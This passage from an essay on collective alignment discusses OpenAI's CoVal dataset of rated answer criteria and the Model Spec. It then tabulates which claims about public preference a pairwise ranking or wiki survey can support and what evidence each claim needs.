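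In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published more of what the participants had written in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 requests. For each request, participants rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. One request came from a manager who wanted a legal way to avoid hiring women. On average, participants favoured both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that doesn't scold. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request, and for this request it includes neither the objection nor the neutral tone.

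The researchers tested the criteria on new answers, partly with new participants. The higher-scoring answer won a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons, so the criteria capture only some of what people were looking for. Hitzig and colleagues don't claim that the dataset represents what all people want.

Both exercises show how people apply values to particular cases, and the criteria record some of their reasons. A ranking of short statements shows neither how people apply values nor why, but it lets them judge a principle directly, and in a wiki survey they can also propose principles for others to consider. In OpenAI's study, the company chose the requests and generated the answers, and participants never saw one another's written criteria.

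OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback the company is investing in. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the guidance around five core values. A list that short would suit a pairwise vote, because five values form only ten pairs. Every participant could vote on every pair, and the organiser could check directly for majority cycles and opposing blocs.

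### Sentences a ranking can support

The sentences below start with the one that needs the least evidence. The first five need only votes on pairs, provided the organiser collects them in the right way from the right people. The last four also need answers to other kinds of questions.

| Sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. "These respondents chose X over Y more often than Y over X." | The number of direct votes for each, with sides chosen at random |
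| 2. "X did well against the other options in this pool." | An average win rate from evenly sampled or reweighted pairs, with a list of all options, including those that moderators removed |
| 3. "Most of these respondents prefer X to Y." | One count per person, a majority clearly larger than the margin of error, and repeated pairs to check that answers are steady |
| 4. "Most residents prefer X to Y." | The same result from a random sample of residents, or from a sample weighted by the characteristics that divide opinion |
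| 5. "Residents put X first." | A clear majority for X over each serious rival, which holds up when the organiser rewords the options |
| 6. "Most residents support X." | A separate question that lets people reject X or say they are unsure |
| 7. "People on both sides of the main divisions support X." | Support for X within each group, including groups that appear only when the organiser links each person's answers |
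| 8. "Residents value what X stands for." | Similar choices in different cases, including some where the choice costs the voter something, and reasons that match |
| 9. "The public holds that X." | Sentences 4, 6 and 8, confirmed after people have heard the evidence and the best opposing arguments, with the remaining disagreement reported |

Sentence 9 also depends on which reading of the vote is right. If X is a claim about what is true or best, the organiser needs a reason to think informed people judge such matters well. If X is a settlement between people who want different things, those who lost need a reason to accept it, such as an equal vote and a fair chance to add their own option to the pool.

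Respondents in the AI risk survey usually chose "sufficient regulations" over the other statements in the pool and seldom chose to get rid of regulations. Their votes support sentence 2. "People want regulation" is a version of sentence 6, and the survey included no question of that kind.
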